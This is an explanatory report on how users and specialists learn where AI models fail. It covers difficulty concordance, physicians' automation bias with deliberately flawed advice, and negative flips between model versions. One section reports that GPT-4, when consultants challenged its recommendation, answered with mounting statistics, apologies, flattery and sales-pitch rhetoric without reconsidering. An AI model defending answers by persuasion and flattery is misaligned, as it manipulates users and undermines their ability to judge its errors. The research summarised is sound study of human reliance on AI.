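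Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model's failures are confined to the harder questions. A model with perfect concordance would answer everything correctly up to some level of difficulty and nothing above it. Its user could find that level with a few tests and know which answers to accept. Concordance is stricter than a correlation between accuracy and difficulty. If a model gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, its accuracy follows human difficulty closely, but its user still has to check answers at every level.

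Zhou and colleagues found strong correlation but poor concordance. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose for nearly all models and tasks, unlike in the study by Dreyfuss and Raux, perhaps because the questions covered a wider range of difficulty. The addition problems, for example, used numbers of one to 100 digits. But the models still failed on some very easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the easiest level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The main exception was GPT-4 on science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Models further trained to follow instructions were more accurate than the raw versions, but their errors matched difficulty for humans less closely.

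The later models also avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 hardly avoided any. Wrong answers replaced many of the avoidant ones. The raw models had often avoided questions by producing irrelevant text rather than admitting ignorance, so the change was not simply a loss of caution. But users can tell from irrelevant text that the model has failed, which they can't do from a plausible wrong answer. Avoidance also didn't rise reliably with difficulty, so users couldn't treat a refusal as a sign that they had reached the model's limit.

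In a second survey by Zhou and colleagues, people did not reliably make up for this by spotting the errors. Participants, mostly non-experts, were asked to judge whether models' answers were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or say they were unsure. The researchers looked for levels of difficulty at which participants rarely accepted a wrong answer as right, and found them only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both simple to check. Participants could recognise that a question was hard, but they still often accepted wrong answers to it.

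### Whether newer models show the same patterns

Zhou and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering, as leading models now do. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested several, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. It used 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, with official error rates based on hundreds of thousands of examinees.

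Human difficulty still predicted where the models failed, but only weakly. With extended reasoning switched on, it explained 18% of the variation in average accuracy across problems. Of two models with almost the same overall score, one could fail on the problems that people find hard while the other solved the hardest problems and failed on easier ones. Extra reasoning sometimes turned a correct answer to an easy problem into a wrong one. Poor concordance therefore persisted in late 2025, at least in mathematics.

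The strongest models made so few errors that any pattern would be hard to see. With extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, or about two wrong answers in 339. With little reasoning, it scored 37.4%, so a user could infer little about one setting from experience with the other. Park and colleagues marked answers only as right or wrong, so their results don't show whether newer models decline more of the questions they can't answer.

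Findings from other 2026 research differ on how closely models' errors resemble people's. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday problems about cause and effect to 142 people and 46 models and found similar patterns of error. Small changes in wording often made both people and models fail, so a correct answer to one question is limited evidence that a model will answer a nearly identical one correctly. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that classifiers could tell human errors from those of weaker reasoning models more easily than from those of stronger ones. If that holds in professional fields, people's sense of what is difficult should become a better guide to where models err as models improve.

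*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It tested 12 models on everyday questions with a hidden catch, such as the need to bring the car to the car wash. Several weaker models tended to fail on the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the most unusual set of failures. This may be partly because a model that rarely fails has few failures to share. Even so, someone who had learned the common traps from other models would have been less able to predict where Claude Opus 4.7 would fail. They also couldn't have judged how hard a question was for the models by how natural it sounded, because the two were unrelated (a correlation of −0.06).

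A user might ask the model which questions are hard for it. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models rated the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam without solving them. They could identify the hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring to a problem reduced accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and the drop was largest on problems the models had rated easy.

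### An experiment in which easy errors made little difference

If people project human difficulty onto AI systems, errors on easy tasks should make them less willing to use a system than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, choosing either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

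Participants bid less when they saw more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The type of error mattered little. Participants who saw errors on simple diagrams bid about 23 cents and those who saw errors on complex ones bid about 25, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.16).

The bids varied little with the tool's record. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and who wanted only to maximise her average earnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents in the three conditions, a range of 20 cents. The actual range was 6 cents. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's. Anthis and colleagues planned the sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents between easy and hard errors, so they could have missed a smaller one.

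The type of error did affect how useful participants expected AI to be. On a questionnaire given before and after the task, easy errors had a significantly worse effect on these expectations than hard ones. This fits what Dreyfuss and Raux found about beliefs, and it suggests that such a change in belief need not change how much people rely on the tool. Anthis and colleagues also propose that people may accept a pattern of errors unlike a human's if it is easy to see. "Fails on the simple diagrams" is as short a rule as "fails on the complex ones", and seeing ten examples in order of difficulty made either rule easy to notice. A participant who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones without changing her average bid much.

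The exception was people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After five errors, those in this group who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who had seen it fail on complex ones. They also bid 9 cents less than people who followed AI closely and had seen the same errors on simple diagrams. This analysis was exploratory, but people who have heard that AI systems fail at simple things would plausibly be less alarmed when they see it happen.

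### Whether experts generalise differently

These experiments mostly recruited members of the public and didn't compare specialists with lay people on questions from the specialists' own field. There are reasons to expect a difference in either direction.

An expert can distinguish more kinds of task within her field than a layperson can. A layperson who sees a model misstate a filing deadline may conclude that it is bad at law. A lawyer knows that calculating a deadline, summarising a lease and finding a precedent are different tasks, so she has less reason to expect the model to fail at all of them. She is also more likely to be able to tell whether the answer she is generalising from was right, much as knowing French helped participants learn from Whisper's mistakes.

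But an expert also knows more exactly what people in her field find hard, so she has more assumptions about difficulty to project onto a model. In the medical genetics benchmark, a geneticist would probably have been wary of the carrier-risk calculation, because people find such calculations hard, but not of the question about the smallest chromosome. The models got both wrong equally often.

Professional training doesn't reliably prevent such misjudgements. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 experiment in which management consultants with access to GPT-4 became less productive when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. In another experiment they cite, radiologists with high-quality AI predictions were no more accurate in their diagnoses, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight. Both experiments measured how well professionals used AI overall, not what they inferred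 from a particular answer.

The group difference that Anthis and colleagues found depended on familiarity with AI, which domain experts may lack. A physician who has read little about language models might react to a simple arithmetic mistake much as a layperson would, and stop using the model for diagnostic questions it answers well.

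## How well specialists catch errors in their own field

A specialist learns only from the errors she notices. If a lawyer reads a summary that omits a termination clause and sees nothing wrong, she remembers it as a good summary and trusts the next one a little more. Her understanding of the model therefore depends on how many of its errors she catches as well as how many it makes.

### How missed errors distort experience

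Let *e* be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, and *d* the share of those errors that the user detects. If she never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one, the error rate she sees is

*e* × *d*.

Suppose a new version makes half as many errors as the old one, but its errors are harder to spot.

| Per 100 answers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 10 |
| Share of errors she detects | 50% | 20% |
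| Errors she sees | 10 | 2 |
| Errors she misses | 10 | 8 |
| Accuracy as she sees it | 90% | 98% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 90% |

The specialist sees a fivefold drop in errors, although the model's errors have only halved. The number of errors she misses hardly changes. If her work requires 95% accuracy, she will conclude that she can stop checking, although the new version is only 90% accurate. If she then reads less closely and catches only one error in ten, she will see just one error in 100 answers, and the model will seem to have improved again.

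If she also wrongly rejects 5% of the right answers, she counts 14 apparent errors with the old version and 6.5 with the new one. The ratio is close to the true twofold improvement, but only by coincidence, and she now believes that some right answers are wrong.

Professionals' own reports of error rates estimate *e* × *d*, the rate of errors they notice. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom used AI scribes, which draft consultation notes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the notes. The true rate could be much higher if they miss many. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor, but they could judge only the ones they had found. They had also begun to learn where errors occur, with 38% reporting more of them when several patients or carers were in the room and 35% when the patient had a complex history.

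To measure *d*, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. The judges in Zhou and colleagues' study, mostly non-experts, often accepted wrong answers as right. Specialists should do better, though invented references have got past peer reviewers and lawyers. The best evidence on how much better comes from medicine, where researchers in several experiments have deliberately given physicians wrong advice.

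### Physicians given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

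Physicians who saw unaltered ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Neither the training nor the freedom to ignore ChatGPT was enough to prevent the lower scores.

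The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so the difference may have arisen because the wrong advice led some physicians to abandon a correct diagnosis, because others lacked the correct answer that the comparison group could read, or both. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that measured accuracy without AI. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline, so at least some of the harm in such experiments comes from advice that misleads people.

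*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 successor trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, which followed a similar plan with a newer model. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. This time every physician received the flawed recommendations, but half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), who had evidently missed some errors they could have caught with a warning. But the ratings came from three other language models, so they gave physicians extra information about each case as well as a reason to be careful.

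In both trials, the researchers put errors they had chosen into half the cases, far more than a physician would normally see. A model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than these.

### When a source seems to support the error

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested physicians using a model's own mistakes. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering and cites what it finds. In this experiment it ran on Meta's Llama-4 Scout. Each of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own answer.

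The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, so CORA helped on balance. But the published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or one in eight, and that the physicians ended with the right answer in only 31 of those 92. They may have recognised other errors without knowing the right answer. If they caught only those 31, though, they would have seen an error in about one of every 24 answers, and CORA's error rate would have seemed about a third of what it was.

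In 48 of the 92 decisions, the physician had answered correctly before seeing CORA's wrong answer. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these 48 decisions (64.6%). They did so in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

The physicians' rule was sensible. On questions where most of the physicians who rated the sources found at least one that supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% on the rest. But errors that pass this test become more convincing. A lawyer who opens a cited judgment will catch a citation that doesn't support the claim, but if a passage seems to support a wrong conclusion, checking may make her surer of the mistake.

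The effect of the sources themselves is less certain. Chanda and colleagues told physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but a physician already persuaded by the answer may have judged its sources more favorably. The comparison also rests on only 48 decisions.

Physicians also made the opposite mistake, failing to adopt CORA's answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they were wrong and it was right. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier randomised trial with a similar problem. GPT-4 did well on its own, but physicians with access to it were not significantly better at diagnosis than physicians using conventional resources.

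### Experts compared with novices

Showing experts and novices the same errors can test whether expertise protects people from wrong advice. The clearest comparison comes from radiology and did not involve a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had written. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

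| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the system's suggestions were right, so a test using only a reliable system would have suggested that experience hardly mattered. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave a wrong rating more than half the time. All of them had just seen the system get ten mammograms in a row right, and a user might see a similar run of correct answers over months with a good version of a model.

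Other comparisons within medicine also suggest that expertise protects against accepting wrong AI output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents at two levels of training on written breast-imaging cases, with risk estimates from a language model. It found a strong protective effect of training (odds ratio 0.09), although the small sample makes the size of the effect very uncertain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. The result for non-specialists suggests that protection depends on knowing the particular field, so a dermatologist who asks about a heart condition may have little more protection than a trainee.

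The largest comparison seems to show that medical training protects people almost completely from a model's errors, but the study's design makes this hard to establish. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin conditions. Participants saw an image classifier's prediction either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, one of which was written by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. The lay participants had to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from ordinary moles. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points when shown alone and by 21.1 points when shown with a GPT-4V explanation. Wrong predictions made almost no difference to the physicians' accuracy.

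However, the physicians had a much harder task. They had to name the disease themselves, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. There were therefore few correct answers for wrong advice to overturn, so their results might have looked much the same whether or not they were good at resisting it.

Xu and colleagues partly dealt with the difference in tasks by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students were more likely than the physicians to be "deferential", which the researchers defined as getting right answers only when the AI system was right. That definition also covers a student who ignored the system but didn't know the answers to the cases it got wrong. So the comparison shows that physicians did better than students when the system was wrong, but not how much of that came from knowing the answer and how much from being willing to disagree.

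In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, Xu attributes the advantage to how people use an explanation. An expert can test it against what she already knows, whereas someone with less experience may treat it as part of the evidence. This fits the results from CORA, where physicians usually kept a correct answer if they could see that the sources didn't support the alternative. It also suggests that experts should be less protected on questions where they have no firm answer of their own.

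### Time pressure, order and confidence

Specialists at work may know enough to catch an error but lack the time to do so. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this with pathology experts, who estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue images was above or below 25%. They did this first alone and then with an AI system that was not a language model. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts changed their answer to match the system's 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

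The experts gave in to wrong advice in those 38 cases, about 7% of the total, and did so about as often with time pressure as without it. But when they followed wrong advice under pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. These figures are descriptive and come from a reduced sample. The experiment included no novices, so it can't show whether time pressure narrows the gap between experts and everyone else.

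The two trials with ChatGPT don't settle the matter either, since neither compared different time limits. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* offers some indirect support for the worry about time. It reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and a deadline makes any check harder to complete. For the lawyer with five minutes left before a midnight deadline, having no time to open the judgment may matter more than becoming more credulous.

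Seeing an AI system's answer first can also weaken physicians' protection against its errors. In the dermatology study, some physicians diagnosed each photograph before seeing the AI system's answer, while others saw its answer from the start. With GPT-4V explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw the answer from the start. When that group looked at the photographs again with the answer hidden, however, average accuracy was about the same for both groups. Most people who use a language model to save work will see its answer first, because they want to avoid working out their own.

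Assured prose from a model could make an expert too sure of a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in lay people. When the AI system was wrong, GPT-4V's explanations made lay people's confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy. The explanations had the opposite effect in physicians, for whom the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without AI. Physicians were also slightly more confident overall. On this evidence, confident explanations are a greater danger to novices than to experts, at least when the expert reads the explanation critically.

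### Challenging the model's answer

A specialist who suspects an error will often ask the model about it. Experiments at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, show the limits of asking. For the first, the firm recruited 758 of its junior consultants. The tasks included a business problem with a right answer, on which the researchers expected GPT-4 to mislead anyone who relied on it completely. Dreyfuss and Raux cite this experiment, in which access to GPT-4 made some consultants less productive.

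A later study, which Walsh describes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, followed 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output while choosing which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the replies. When a consultant first challenged its recommendation, GPT-4 typically gave more statistics to support it. It answered further questions with apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but didn't change the recommendation. If the consultant continued, the exchange came to resemble a sales pitch, with replies that combined claims of credibility, logical argument and attempts at rapport.

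Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study included 244 consultants. If the 72 were the ones in that group who tried to validate an answer, about seven in ten never did, so the quality of GPT-4's replies to a challenge made no difference to them.

Downes, a critic of the study, points out that it used the 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models may respond differently. Downes also doubts that the problem had a correct answer. If it had none, a model that defends its recommendation is not necessarily defending an error. The logged replies from GPT-4 to challenges also don't measure how often the consultants gave in.

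Even so, challenging a model's answer is informative only if the model responds differently when it is wrong. If it defends right and wrong answers equally well, its reply doesn't help the consultant tell which kind she has, and she may mistake the longer argument for new evidence. A model that backed down whenever anyone questioned it would be equally uninformative. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat, which for a lawyer means reading the judgment rather than asking the model whether it is sure.

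### Whether understanding the system helps

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who understand a model better catch more of its errors. The 48 participants had little experience of AI writing assistants and were not specialists in any relevant field, though all used English daily at work or in their studies. Each wrote a cover letter for a job with suggestions from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

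Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced suggestions. The second group did better on questions about how the system worked and later rated it as easier to use, but their letters contained more language errors (a moderate difference of 0.67 standard deviations). They also accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The letters were otherwise about equally good. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made participants trust it too much.

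The result is very uncertain. Only 42% of those who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others, although the researchers found no sign that this explained the difference in faulty suggestions accepted. The difference was in the opposite direction in their eight-person pilot, where 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the system worked contained mistakes, compared with 22% of those accepted by people who didn't.

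The longer video also taught participants how the assistant generated text, but not which of its suggestions would be wrong. People in both groups noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes, so the video gave neither group a better understanding of where the assistant errs. Similarly, a lawyer who attends a seminar on how language models predict the next word may become more comfortable with her model without getting better at noticing that a termination clause is missing.

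## How a new version changes which answers are wrong

Everything the lawyer has learned about her model, from her own checks or from colleagues, describes the system as it was when the errors occurred. The system can change in at least five ways, and she may notice only one or two.

### What can change

New named versions are the easiest change to see, and they now arrive quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one capability index. GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

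Most professionals don't switch to whichever model is leading, so the pace of releases within one model family matters more to them. Epoch AI lists six versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus released between May 2025 and May 2026, or about one every ten weeks. To rule out a 1% error rate on one kind of question in that time, a lawyer would have to check about six answers of that kind every working day.

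A provider can also change the system behind a model's name without changing the name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers alter a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its safety policies and the infrastructure that runs it, while customers' software keeps sending questions to the same address. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in 189 model services from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the possible first pieces of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, but a sudden and lasting shift suggests that the system has changed.

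Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per service per year. None occurred in the 19 services from OpenAI. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to be the most stable. The method can detect a single step of extra training, but it can't show whether the answers got better or worse, or whether the provider changed the model or only the machines running it. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

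Some services may also route each question to a larger or smaller model, depending on the question or how busy the system is. Chauvin and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure it. A lawyer who asked two similar questions in one afternoon could then get answers from models with different error boundaries. If she thought both came from one model, its errors would seem as erratic as Marvin's in the hardest version of the assembly-line game.

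When a provider adds search, the answer depends on both the model and the documents the system finds. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language model systems safely, lists models, search indexes and tools among the parts that change repeatedly. Search can correct an outdated answer, but it also allows a new kind of error, such as repeating a mistake from a web page.

Finally, providers retire old models. OpenAI classes each model as active, deprecated (still available, but with an announced end) or shut down. *Deprecation notice*, a message to developers, announced that OpenAI would withdraw a set of older models over three to six months, starting on July 23, 2026. Retirement forces people who would have kept the old version to switch, and it prevents them from comparing the two versions' answers to the same question.

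### Negative flips and the compatibility score

A negative flip is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. To measure how well an update preserves correct answers, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, borrowed an idea from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Let *A*₁(*x*) be 1 if the old version answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *A*₂(*x*) be the same for the new version. The compatibility score is

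*C* = Σ *A*₁(*x*) *A*₂(*x*) / Σ *A*₁(*x*),

which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. The negative flip rate is the share that it loses:

NFR = Σ *A*₁(*x*) (1 − *A*₂(*x*)) / Σ *A*₁(*x*) = 1 − *C*.

Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and the new one gets 850 right but misses 48 of the 800 that the old one got right. The new version then gets 98 of the other 200 right.

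| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 752 | 48 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 98 | 102 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The compatibility score is 752/800, or 0.94, and the negative flip rate is 6%. Before the update, a user who knew the old error boundary perfectly would accept the 800 right answers and recheck the other 200. If she does the same after the update, she accepts 48 errors and rechecks 98 answers that have become right. With the payoffs of the assembly-line game, her total falls from 3,200 to 2,240, whereas someone who knew the new boundary would earn 3,400. She may also take a while to notice the change, because if the 48 errors are spread evenly among the answers she accepts, ten spot checks would miss all of them 54% of the time.

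The two accuracy figures alone don't determine how many answers flipped. The new version gets 150 questions wrong, and the old version could have got any number of those right, from none to all, so the compatibility score could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the new version would get wrong 15% of the 800 questions the old version got right, or 120, and score 0.85. A score of 0.94 therefore means the versions share many errors. The range of possible scores narrows as models improve, because a version that gets 98% of questions right can't have lost more than 2 in every 100.

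The score counts every lost answer equally, but a user is at risk only from those she would accept without checking. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a person's mental model if every correct answer that she trusted remains correct. For the lawyer, this depends only on the contract summaries, since she never trusted the citations. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that developers can reduce negative flips during training, for example by teaching the new model to imitate the old one. But a higher score across all users doesn't guarantee that the answers one specialist relies on will stay correct.

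### Flips that happen without an update

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so some answers would flip even without an update. Suppose a model always gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 right half the time and never gets the other 100 right. It will score about 800 on any attempt. On a second attempt, it will miss about 50 of the 800 it got right the first time and correctly answer about 50 that it missed. Its negative flip rate will be about 6%, as high as in the example above.

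Small studies of drift are hard to interpret because changes of one or two answers could easily be chance. *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* asked ChatGPT-4 the same 51 yes-or-no questions three times. It got 47 right on the first day. Fifteen days later, two of those answers had become wrong and one wrong answer had become right, and by day 180 it got 50 right. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* found larger changes over almost a year. Of 12 clinical scenarios, Gemini changed its answer on seven, Copilot on five and ChatGPT on four. Some new answers were closer to medical guidelines and others were further away.

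Researchers would have to ask each version the same question many times to separate the effect of an update from chance. An error that a user accepts harms her whether it came from the update or from chance. But an error caused by chance may disappear the next time she asks, so she gains little by learning to avoid that question.

### Measured changes between versions

The first measurements came from simple classifiers rather than language models. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether convicts would reoffend, whether patients would die in hospital and whether borrowers would default. They trained each classifier on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. Every replacement was better overall, but kept only 40% to 76% of its predecessor's correct predictions, with the lowest figure for a classifier that predicted hospital deaths. However, classifiers trained on 200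 examples are weak, and some of their correct predictions were probably lucky, so updating an already good system might do much less damage.

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* drew wide attention to the problem by comparing versions of ChatGPT on several tasks. It is now mainly of historical interest. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the versions were openly different, so the comparison didn't show that OpenAI had changed a model behind a fixed version name. Critics also objected that some of the measured drift was a change in format rather than ability. For instance, if a test runs a model's code exactly as returned, a correct program will fail when a new version adds formatting marks around it. A programmer would ignore the marks, but they could break software that uses the answer automatically.

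Sheng and Lu (2026) counted the flips directly in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They compared five pairs of successive open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none used extended reasoning. Each model answered every question once, always choosing the most likely next word, which removes most of the random variation. The table shows the lowest and highest negative flip rates among the five updates.

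| Test | Type of question | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice, many subjects | 24.7–29.3% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice, advanced science | 29.4–47.2% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 2.6–23.6% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 5.2–55.2% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 10.4–25.4% |
| MBPP | Short programs | 10.1–14.0% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. Qwen3, for example, scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro, but it missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

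Some of these losses came from guessing, not from lost knowledge. The models scored little better than chance on GPQA, which offers four options per question. If the old version guessed an answer correctly and the new version also guesses, the new version has a three-in-four chance of being wrong. The leading commercial models guess less often on such tests and make fewer errors of any kind, so their flip rates should be lower.

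Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested commercial models on a task closer to professional judgment. Each model read a search query and a passage, then graded the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. The researchers counted a grade as correct if it matched a human assessor's. They used two prompts, UMBRELA and EXAM. With UMBRELA, the model grades the passage directly. With EXAM, it rates how well the passage answers a set of questions about the query, and the grade is derived from those ratings.

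When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, 28.0% of judgments went from right to wrong with UMBRELA and 11.5% with EXAM. Both figures make sense as shares of all judgments. On that basis, GPT-5 Mini got wrong about 48% of the judgments its predecessor had got right with UMBRELA, and about 25% with EXAM. Overall accuracy with EXAM still rose slightly, from about 45% to 48%. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgments, but that can't be correct. GPT-4o Mini was right about 58% of the time with UMBRELA, so losing 28% of those judgments would have left GPT-5 Mini with an accuracy of at least 42%, and it scored about 37%.

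Smaller updates made fewer correct judgments wrong. Google released Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash within three and a half months in 2026. In the move from 3.7 to 3.8, 2.3% of all judgments with UMBRELA went from correct to wrong, or about 5% of those that had been correct. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times to rule out chance, and its total accuracy barely changed. But a model can reach the same total with different errors each time, so this check does less to rule out chance for a loss of 2.3% than for one of 28%.

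### GPT-4 on a medical exam

In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 much as a physician would use it, through the ordinary ChatGPT web interface. They asked it 191 practice questions for the British medical licensing exam in June 2023 and again in December 2024, choosing "GPT-4" from the menu both times. Users of that interface can't select a dated version, and OpenAI doesn't announce every change behind the name. Correct answers rose from 168 to 179 when GPT-4 was given the multiple-choice options and from 130 to 156 when it answered in its own words.

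The published totals and *p*-values are enough to work out the flips. McNemar's test, which the researchers used, is based only on the questions whose mark changed. Its *p*-value is the probability that the same number of coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the gains and losses did. For answers with options, a net gain of 11 and a *p*-value of 0.027 fit only one combination, 16 answers gained and 5 lost. That gives a compatibility score of 0.97. The same method gives the following results for answers without options.

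| Subject | Right in June 2023 | Lost by December 2024 | Gained by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 48 | 0 | 4 |
| Investigation | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Core knowledge | 23 | 3 | 7 |
| Management | 22 | 6 | 16 |
| Pharmacology | 20 | 3 | 9 |
| All subjects | 130 | 14 | 40 |

The compatibility score without options was therefore about 0.89. The published *p*-value of 1.00 for all subjects together must be a mistake, because a net gain of 26 questions can't produce a value that high. The *p*-values for the individual subjects fit the published totals.

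GPT-4 improved most on management questions, which ask how to treat a patient, going from 22 right answers to 32. It also lost the largest share of its earlier correct answers there, 6 of 22. It improved less on diagnosis questions but lost none of its correct answers. A physician who heard that GPT-4 had become much better at management might reasonably have checked its management answers less carefully, even on questions it used to get right. The numbers are small, and GPT-4 answered each question only once per round, so some of the losses may be due to chance.

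### Where the new errors fall

An expert could anticipate some negative flips. In Sheng and Lu's multiple-choice tests, they tended to occur where the old version had been unsure of its correct answer. On MMLU-Pro, the chance that the old version had been less confident on a flipped question than on one that stayed correct was between 74% and 84%, where 50% would mean no relationship. Users rarely see a model's confidence, but a physician who noticed the old version giving different answers to the same question would have good reason to check that question again after the update.

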